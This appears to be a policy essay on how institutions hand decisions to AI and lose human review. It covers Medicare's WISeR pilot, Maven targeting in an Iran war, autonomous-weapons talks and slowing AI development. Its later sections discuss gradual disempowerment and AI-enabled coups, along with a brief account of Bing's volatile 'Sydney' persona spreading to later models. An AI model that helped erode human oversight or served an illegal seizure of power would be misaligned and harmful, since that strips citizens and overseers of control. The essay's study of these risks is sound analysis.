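US agencies must usually announce a binding rule in advance and invite public comments. Talbert argues that a software change may need the same treatment if officials are required to use the software in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, the change limits lawful reasoning across many cases, and the software's output becomes part of the record that courts review.

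An agency could reply that such software only organises its work, and federal law exempts many procedural rules from this process. It could add that it updates its programs constantly and cannot consult the public about every new screen. Talbert would exclude minor changes for this reason. But somebody must decide which changes are minor, and outsiders can't challenge that decision if they never learn about the change. Publishing a short description of each significant change would take less work than consulting on it, and would at least let a claimant's lawyer ask what an examiner had been unable to enter in the software.

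### Medicare pays contractors from the spending they prevent

Traditional Medicare used to pay for most treatments without approving them first. The US government's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot adds checks for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states with 6.4 million Medicare members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*. The checks started on 15 January 2026 and could continue until the end of 2031.

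Six technology companies, each in a different state, use AI to help review treatment requests and claims for Medicare. A doctor can request approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the company check the claim before Medicare pays. Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out these terms in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025).

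This puts a human in the loop where a mistake would do the most harm to a patient. However, the clinician reviews cases for a contractor that earns more when it refuses more, because CMS pays it a percentage of the spending its refusals prevent. To calculate that spending, CMS multiplies the number of refused requests that never led to a paid claim by the average past payment for that treatment, then deducts a share for claims that its ordinary checks would have refused anyway.

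Suppose a contractor's refusals prevent 1,000 claims that would have averaged $2,000 each. If Medicare previously refused 3% of such claims, the saving counts as $1.94 million. At a hypothetical rate of 10%, the contractor would earn $194,000 for these refusals and nothing for the requests it approved.

CMS built in several safeguards. A contractor must return its payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal, though this is a weak check on wrongful refusals if few people appeal. It also cannot collect several payments by refusing the same request repeatedly within 120 days. CMS audits decisions and reduces payments for poor quality, but only by 5% to 10%, according to a CMS guide that the digital rights group EFF obtained through its lawsuit. In the example, the largest reduction would cost the contractor $19,400, which it could recover by preventing about 11% more claims. CMS can also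 withhold payment altogether or end the contract.

WISeR is meant to address a real problem. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the treatments WISeR covers, rose by nearly 700% in two years. The health department's inspector general warned of possible fraud. Abe Sutton, who directs the centre in charge of WISeR, said the programme aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care.

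Early results show that the programme has reduced treatment. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes research by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and the other treatments by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports no significant change in services outside the programme, which makes it more likely that the checks caused the fall. Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether patients had lost wasteful care or care they needed.

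The CMS records that EFF obtained show serious problems with the launch. Contractors were supposed to respond within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. These totals do not show how many refusals were wrong. Another contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. Patients in Ohio, where Innovaccer was the contractor, therefore had automatic approval for a time, while patients elsewhere faced a review.

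In Texas, the doctors who review proposed refusals evidently do not accept them all. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the contractor there approved about 62% of requests initially and 84% after a physician's review. That would mean reviewers reversed about 58% of the initial refusals. So many reversals suggest that the first check rejected many valid requests, or that the requesting doctors had to send missing documents later.

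Members of Congress have found it hard to judge the programme. In a June 2026 letter, they asked CMS for basic figures by state, including approvals, refusals, appeals and waiting times (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). CMS plans an independent evaluation, but patients in the six states are already subject to the checks.

*U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded in May that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that the health department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The department had called the notice guidance and stressed that Medicare's coverage criteria stayed the same, but GAO reasoned that new procedures could still affect decisions on claims. That reasoning supports Talbert's general point about software, although it concerns a different law and a published notice.

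A House committee took a step towards blocking the programme in June (Olsen, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). In July the Senate voted along party lines against ending it (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, 2026).

### The United Arab Emirates sets a target for AI agents

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a plan to move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years, and to assess agencies on how quickly they adopt them.

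The government argues that AI agents will make public services faster and more efficient. A deadline can help because an agency head risks blame if a new system fails but is rarely blamed for keeping a slow one, even if residents wait weeks for a permit. Agencies may also need to share data before an agent can complete a task. A common target gives them all a reason to start that work, which none of them has much reason to do alone.

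The announcement is not evidence of how much work agents do today, or that the government will reach half by 2028. The target also does not measure how many decisions people would give up. Suppose two ministries each run ten services. In the first, agents answer questions and collect documents for five services, while officials still make every decision. In the second, agents decide who gets a licence in five services. Both ministries have moved half of their services to agents, but only the second has delegated any licensing decisions.

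Assessing agencies on how quickly they introduce AI can also reward managers for using unsafe systems. Suppose a permit office receives 1,000 applications a week and plans to introduce an AI agent in March. A test in February shows that the agent wrongly refuses one applicant in 50. If the manager waits 17 weeks for a better version, the office avoids about 340 wrongful refusals but gets a worse assessment than if she had introduced the agent on time. If she doesn't wait, those refusals may not count against her. The government could change that incentive by also counting wrongful refusals and letting managers postpone an unsafe system without penalty.

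## How competition pushes firms and armed forces to drop human review

The permit office manager hurries because her government assesses her on speed. A firm or an army can face the same pressure without an official target, because it may lose to a rival that decides faster.

### Two insurers and a choice

Suppose two insurers, A and B, each decide whether to keep human review of the claims their systems refuse. Review is slow and expensive, so an insurer that drops it can cut its prices and take customers from the other. If both drop it, neither takes customers from the other, and both have more angry customers. The table shows how many points each insurer gets, with A's points first.

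| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps review | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops review | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps review, A gets 3 points by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. A therefore gains a point by dropping review whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it and get 2 points each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither insurer is reckless, and a promise to keep review doesn't help, because either insurer gains a point by breaking it.

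A fine can lead both insurers to keep review. If a regulator takes 1.5 points from any insurer that drops review, an insurer that drops it gets 2.5 points when its rival keeps review and 0.5 when its rival drops it too. An insurer that keeps review still gets 3 and 1 in those two cases, so both keep it and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 point has this effect, because without a fine, dropping review gains an insurer exactly 1 point in either case. But if the regulator catches only one offender in four, the fine must exceed 4 points.

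Two insurers that compete year after year might keep human review without a regulator. Each could review claims for as long as the other does, and stop for good once the other has. An insurer that stopped first would gain 1 point in the first year but lose 1 point in every later year, so neither would benefit from stopping if they expected to compete for long. However, each insurer would have to notice when the other stopped reviewing claims, and outsiders can rarely tell how long a company's staff spend on a file.

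The pressure to drop review also disappears if an insurer's own mistakes cost it more than it gains from speed. Suppose dropping review costs an insurer 1.5 points in lawsuits and lost customers that the table leaves out. The arithmetic is then the same as for the fine, and both insurers keep review because it is in their own interest. Whether insurers keep review therefore depends largely on who pays for mistakes, and at Cigna, which expected few appeals, patients would mostly have paid.

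### The same choice in war

Rival armies may each have to decide whether a person must approve every strike. A missile launcher may drive away while an officer checks a photograph, so an army that skips the check may hit launchers that a more careful enemy would miss.

Besides speed, jamming and a shortage of people push armed forces to drop human review. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains that most drones need a continuous link to an operator. Jamming can cut that link, and a drone that must wait for approval then can't attack. A typical Ukrainian or Russian mission also needs three to six people to hit one target with one small drone.

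Much of the harm from a mistaken strike falls on civilians in another country, who have even less power over the army than patients have over an insurer. But some mistakes hurt the army that makes them. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that a US strike in Somalia in September 2016 killed up to 22 members of friendly forces (Shabibi, 2026). Mistaken strikes can also waste missiles and turn allies against a war.

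An army's beliefs about its enemy can also affect whether it keeps human review. Suppose dropping review loses an army 1.5 points through its own errors, but gains it speed worth 1 point against an enemy that keeps review and 2 points against one that doesn't. The army will then keep review only if it expects the enemy to. Exaggerated reports about the enemy could therefore end review on both sides. CSIS argues that the United States must start experimenting with autonomy now because Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine, but writes in the same paper that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone and that Russia has come closest.

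The Pentagon is reorganising to move faster. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to provide drones and robots to the whole US military. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 2027 as the target for the command's first operations. According to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation. The command's creation does not show that the Pentagon has chosen to drop human review, because the command could still require a person to approve every strike.

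### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The department first issued it in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

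The directive does not require a human in the loop, and Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out that it does not ban any particular weapon. A commander who decides where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon may be exercising appropriate judgment, even if nobody approves the individual strike. Baum and Laux would call this anticipatory control.

CSIS thinks people read the directive too narrowly, as a rule about drones and munitions. It wants the definition to include software that selects targets and directs the weapons. But even under this definition, software would not count as autonomous if a person had to approve each strike, however quickly they did so.

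On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). On 16 September Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the policy in force. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, although it could have issued one without announcing it.

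Congress may set its own limits. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep people in authority over lethal force. The provision will be binding only if it remains in the bill and the bill becomes law.

The Pentagon also has softer guidelines, but few people to help apply them. In October the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials responsible for 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "responsible AI" principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, though some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that teaches these principles had permission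 to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### How many targets Maven produced

Maven, the best-known military AI system, began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to help analysts find objects in drone footage. The current Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence to suggest and rank targets. The United States used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

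People now associate the figure of 5,000 targets a day with that war. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, for example, reports that Maven's output rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to more than 5,000 "during the Iran war". It cites Wired magazine and an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of Maven.

Wired's article drew on *Project Maven*, a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. According to Hvylya's summary of the article, computer vision raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to 1,000, and language models then raised it to 5,000. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, traces the claim to a single official at the agency, who told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, allowing the United States to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. The official was describing what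 the military could do, not what it did in Iran.

The counts from the war are much lower than 5,000 targets a day, which would have come to 150,000 in a month. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a total of 13,000 after a month, or about 430 a day. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports the Trump administration's figure of 11,000 on the war's 32nd day, or about 340 a day. Both averages fit CSIS's estimate, cited in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks.

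These figures cover only targets that US forces struck. Maven may have proposed many more. The number that people rejected would be good evidence of how carefully they reviewed its proposals, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released it.

### What is known about human review

The military's goals leave little time for review. In 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the geospatial agency's director, said that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" about targets in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target (Breaking Defense, 2025). One person making all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of reporting by two US newspapers, reports that Maven let about 20 people do work that once took 2,000 analysts. If those 20 people divided 1,000 decisions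 among themselves, they would have 72 seconds for each.

Reviewers did not necessarily have to work at that speed on the first day of the war. Twenty people working 12 hours each could have spent more than 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, and officers may have checked many of the targets before the war began. So the totals do not show that review was nominal.

NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that people still fired the weapons, and quotes a military spokesman saying that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". That suggests a person took part in the decisions, but doesn't show what they could see, how long they had or whether they could safely refuse. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Newsmax. At a congressional hearing in September, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn warned that "the approval button alone does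 not demonstrate the control". She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system.

A careful reviewer might have caught the worst known mistake of the war. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found that a US cruise missile had probably hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Money.bg reports that the strike relied on outdated coordinates from military intelligence. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and the bright murals on its walls were visible. As with the payslip in the benefits office, a reviewer would have needed time and a reason to look at the evidence.

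Nobody has publicly established what part Maven played in that strike, and people can bomb the wrong building from an old map without any AI. According to Democracy Now!, the Pentagon was investigating the question in March. Three senators later asked for an inquiry into reports that an AI targeting platform had used the old data (Gulf News, *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*).

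An army that doesn't study its mistakes is unlikely to consider the harm they cause when it decides how much human review to keep. In May the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff, that its data platform had lost its funding, and that a senior committee had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told the September hearing that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to the wrongful targeting of civilians, according to Military Times. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven's early introduction there, and found no evidence that the system reduced it. The increase could have had other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that AI makes strikes safer.

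The benefit of speed is also uncertain. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If he is right, armies that drop human review may gain less of an advantage than they expect.

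### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers of military AI compete too, and a supplier that insists on limits can lose its customer to one that doesn't. At the start of the war, Maven used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hours before the first strikes on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Newsmax reported that by April the Pentagon was considering Google, xAI and OpenAI as replacements.

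The Pentagon nevertheless kept using Claude during the war because it depended on it too heavily to stop. The invented insurer was in the same position after its handlers had left. This dependence also supports the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk, since a supplier that could change or withdraw a model might disrupt a military operation. CSIS argues more generally that the military should own such software, so that a chief executive's decisions cannot affect it. On this view, a government answerable to voters should decide how the country fights, within the law.

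Anthropic argues that a company can refuse to supply its product for uses it considers unacceptable, and that the government unlawfully punished it for doing so. The senators who asked for the Minab inquiry took a similar view and described the Pentagon's treatment of an unnamed AI company as harassment. A supplier's limits can act as a check when the government's rules are loose or under revision. But they are a poor substitute for public rules, because the next supplier may not insist on them.

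These restrictions would not have guaranteed careful review. Claude recommended and ranked targets in Iran while the restrictions were still in place. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a system if a person must approve each of its proposals, even if that person has only a few seconds to decide.

Courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one unconstitutional, as retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other 2–1, accepting the government's security argument. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

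Meanwhile, the June memorandum made the government's position general policy. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). It also bars suppliers from disabling a deployed model without approval, as The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports. The ban on disabling models protects the military from losing a system in the middle of an operation, but the contract rule gives suppliers less reason to insist on human review, because they could lose the contract by doing so.

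### The Geneva conference

A treaty could discourage states from dropping human review, as a regulator's fine could discourage firms. The obvious forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

Its members held their five-yearly review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters.

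Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons require new law. Humanitarian law already requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions, and some governments consider that enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants specific rules because the effects of these weapons are hard to predict and limit. According to Anews, the person who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. That person would struggle to judge in advance whether an attack was lawful.

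The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend in 2028 whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites AP, notes that the agreement creates no new restrictions. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

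The consensus rule gives a veto to the states that expect to gain most from autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) complained before the conference that some states had for years used the rule to prevent progress. Supporters of a treaty could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto and 163 states backed a call for negotiations in October. But a treaty made there would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined it. If they stayed out, the strongest armies would remain free to drop human review while the states that joined kept it.

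Even if every state signed a treaty requiring human review, somebody would have to check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors did this for a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 nuclear missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors told the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads emitted. Software offers no comparable physical measurement. A drone's owner could install an update that removes the wait for human approval soon after an inspector has seen it work.

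Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures in which countries share information about their military AI. These measures could help armies that would keep human review if they trusted each other to do the same. But because they impose no penalty, they wouldn't help when each army gains from dropping review whatever the other does.

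### Slowing AI developers together

AI companies face a similar choice about their own research. A company that stops to examine a new model before using it to build the next may fall behind one that doesn't. This gives worried developers a reason to ask for a rule that applies to every company.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

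In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the proposal developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This wait would give people time to find problems in a model before it influenced the next one, although they would still need the skill and authority to act on what they found.

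Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. If complying with a law costs $50 million a year, for example, a company with billions in revenue can afford it, but a start-up may have to close.

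The objection is worth taking seriously because some of the companies that lead the market called for the slowdown. But a sincere developer would also ask for a law that binds its rivals, since slowing down alone would put it at a disadvantage. The leaders' support therefore fits both explanations, and the details of the law would be better evidence of the companies' motives. A rule that applied only to the most expensive training runs would spare most start-ups, and companies would find it harder to influence evaluators they neither chose nor paid.

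A US law would also leave foreign developers free to continue. If US companies waited 90 days before each major step and Chinese companies didn't, US companies would lose part of their lead each time. The employees asked for an international effort, which would avoid this problem if governments could verify that developers were complying. The White House Accord relies on voluntary commitments, so companies can break any promise that becomes too burdensome to keep.

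## Whether many separate delegations could end human control of institutions

The insurer, the benefits agency and the army each handed decisions to software for its own reasons, mostly to save time or money. None of them set out to weaken people's control over insurance, welfare or war. Some researchers nevertheless think that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through enough such choices, which they call gradual disempowerment.

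Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the term for a catastrophe that needs no sudden leap in AI's abilities and no AI system that seeks power. Their argument has six premises:

1. Governments, markets and other large institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep institutions that way partly through deliberate acts such as voting, and partly because institutions cannot work without human labour and thought.
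3. If AI does that work instead, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where an institution already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Damage in one part of society can spread to the others.
6. If enough institutions drift away from what people want, people will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

The early premises have better support than the later ones.

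### Why institutions serve people at all

A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, even if none of them cares about her. She can pay for it because someone pays for her work too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and that pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of the economy for more than a century. They argue that markets serve people mainly because people do most of the work and most of the buying.

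States also need people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to build schools and avoid provoking a revolt. The best evidence for this comes from rentier states, which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes. Their governments need less from citizens and can spend the money on keeping the army and the elite loyal.

Not every oil producer fits the pattern. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still is one, so strong institutions can apparently survive a large income that doesn't come from citizens' work. Many pensioners do no paid work, yet governments try hard not to offend them because they vote. But Norway still needs Norwegian teachers and police officers, and working people still count the pensioners' votes and pay out their pensions. Nobody has seen whether voting alone would keep a government responsive to its citizens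 if the state needed hardly anyone's work. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point to explain why this dependence is hard to appreciate, but the lack of an example also makes their premise hard to test.

They accept that markets have supported human trafficking and that states have committed atrocities. But they claim that depending on people has limited the harm institutions do, since a state that fails to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapses.

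### What changes when AI does the work

Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, of which £70 billion comes from taxes on people's wages and spending. If people withhold half of those taxes in protest, the government loses £35 billion and probably has to negotiate. If taxes on AI companies' profits instead raise £90 billion and taxes on people's wages and spending raise only £10 billion, the same protest costs the government £5 billion. The protesters can still vote, but they have lost most of their financial leverage.

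Politicians could lose influence as well. Ministers might still sign every law, but their review would be nominal if AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted the text and explained what existing law meant.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, by which they mean beliefs and habits as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could spread ideas without that limit. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. This did little harm, and it shows only that a pattern of machine behaviour can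 spread through published text, with people still doing much of the spreading.

How much leverage people lose depends on how completely AI replaces them. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave far fewer jobs to move to. If AI falls short of that, the remaining workers may be surprisingly powerful. If a port replaces 5,000 dockers with machines but still needs 50 technicians, those 50 can shut it down. However, the technicians may strike only for themselves, and 50 people are much easier to buy off than 5,000.

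Rising pay would not prove that workers are safe. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it takes over the last ones.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, perhaps through shares or a basic income, but have little say over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread AI use to lost jobs, and then to people who cannot afford to survive. This path requires both that AI can do people's jobs and that governments fail at redistribution, so evidence about automation alone cannot show that it will happen.

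Medicare's WISeR pilot illustrates the premise about harmful rewards, because its contractors earn more when their refusals prevent more spending. A clinician reviewing a doubtful request may approve it out of sympathy for the patient, but sympathy would not influence a system trained only to maximise the contractor's income. The same system would be just as effective at maximising a better reward, such as payment for decisions that survive an independent check. AI therefore makes a bad incentive more dangerous mainly when nobody corrects it.

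### How losses could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to protect people from another may only move the problem. If AI takes people's wages, for example, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But a citizen who receives £20,000 a year from the government, instead of paying it £10,000 in tax, no longer has anything to withhold, and the government can threaten to stop the payments. People would then depend entirely on the state staying responsive to them, just when it needed them less.

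Companies can also use their wealth to change politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI companies already have a reason to oppose some regulation, and growing profits would give them more money to do so.

Institutions can correct as well as harm one another through these connections. Governments eventually restricted tobacco, and Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against a ministry's system for profiling unemployed people. The tobacco case shows that harm can spread between institutions, but not that it usually spreads faster than they can correct it. It might do so with AI because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, firms, states and individuals would all have incentives to rely more on AI at the same time. The competition that pushes two insurers to drop human review would also put pressure on the governments that are supposed to restrain them.

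The last premise, about permanence, is the weakest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as a possible catastrophe, even if people survive and prosper. But they point out that delegation alone does not amount to it, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would stop working. Kulveit and colleagues describe plausible ways each could weaken, but they do not show that people could never recover them.

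### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a different argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power illegally usually needs many people to help. Soldiers have to occupy the parliament, police officers arrest the judges, and officials carry out the new orders. These people act as a check on the leader because they can refuse, and that check disappears if the leader replaces them with AI systems that always obey.

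A coup is less likely to succeed when many separate people can refuse to take part. Suppose, for illustration, that a coup needs ten army units and each commander independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If copies of one AI model command all ten units, they will probably all make the same choice. Even if the model also has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is then about 80%. Real commanders influence each other, so the chance that they all obey would be higher than 11%, but they are still less alike than copies of a program.

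Kulveit and colleagues describe the same check. A government that recruits its police and soldiers from the population risks losing their loyalty if it mistreats that population too badly. They add that rulers might want to escape this constraint by using AI, since AI systems that a government successfully controls do not build up power of their own or challenge orders out of personal conviction.

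People are an unreliable check because they often obey. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials recognised that the results were absurd and still demanded repayment. But people can stop a coup if enough of them refuse in the right places, even if others obey. Elections and court rulings may also depend on this check, since somebody has to carry out the result when the losing side objects.

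Engineers could train military and government AI to refuse unlawful orders, and these systems might refuse more consistently than frightened soldiers do. Someone would still have to decide which orders counted as unlawful and prevent the leader from changing the systems later. If the leader controlled both the definition of an unlawful order and changes to the systems, the refusals would offer little protection.

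The two arguments describe different dangers. With gradual disempowerment, control can become so diffuse that nobody, not even the president or the richest shareholder, can change where the institutions are heading. After a coup with obedient AI, a few people have plenty of room to decide and everyone else has almost none. A coup could also happen suddenly, in a country that had automated little besides its security forces.

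Measures against one danger can make the other worse. A central authority that could shut down any AI system could stop a gradual drift, but someone planning a coup would want to seize it. Spreading control across many organisations makes a coup harder, but also makes it harder to stop a competition that all of them dislike. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, warning that relying on the state to protect people from AI also increases the state's power over them.

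### What 272 experts estimated

Nobody can count past cases of gradual disempowerment, so researchers have asked experts to judge how likely related harms are. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

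The survey covered the same 24 risks that the team later looked for in companies' publications. Each expert estimated severity only for the risks they knew about, dividing 100 percentage points for each risk among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations took no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

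Three of the risks concern human control. The first is "loss of human agency", which hardly any large company acknowledged. The second is "governance failure", in which rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI. The third is "competitive dynamics", in which a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures |
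|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 155 | 3.44 or less | 14% | 5% to 10% |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | 3.44 or less | over 5% | 5% to 10% |

The 14% for governance failure is from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* and fits the 14% to 17% range that Saeri and colleagues give for governance failure and competitive dynamics together. The other limits in the table follow from the rankings. Neither governance failure nor loss of human agency was among the five most severe risks, the lowest of which scored 3.44. With practical measures, all 24 risks stayed above 5%, but only five others stayed above 10%.

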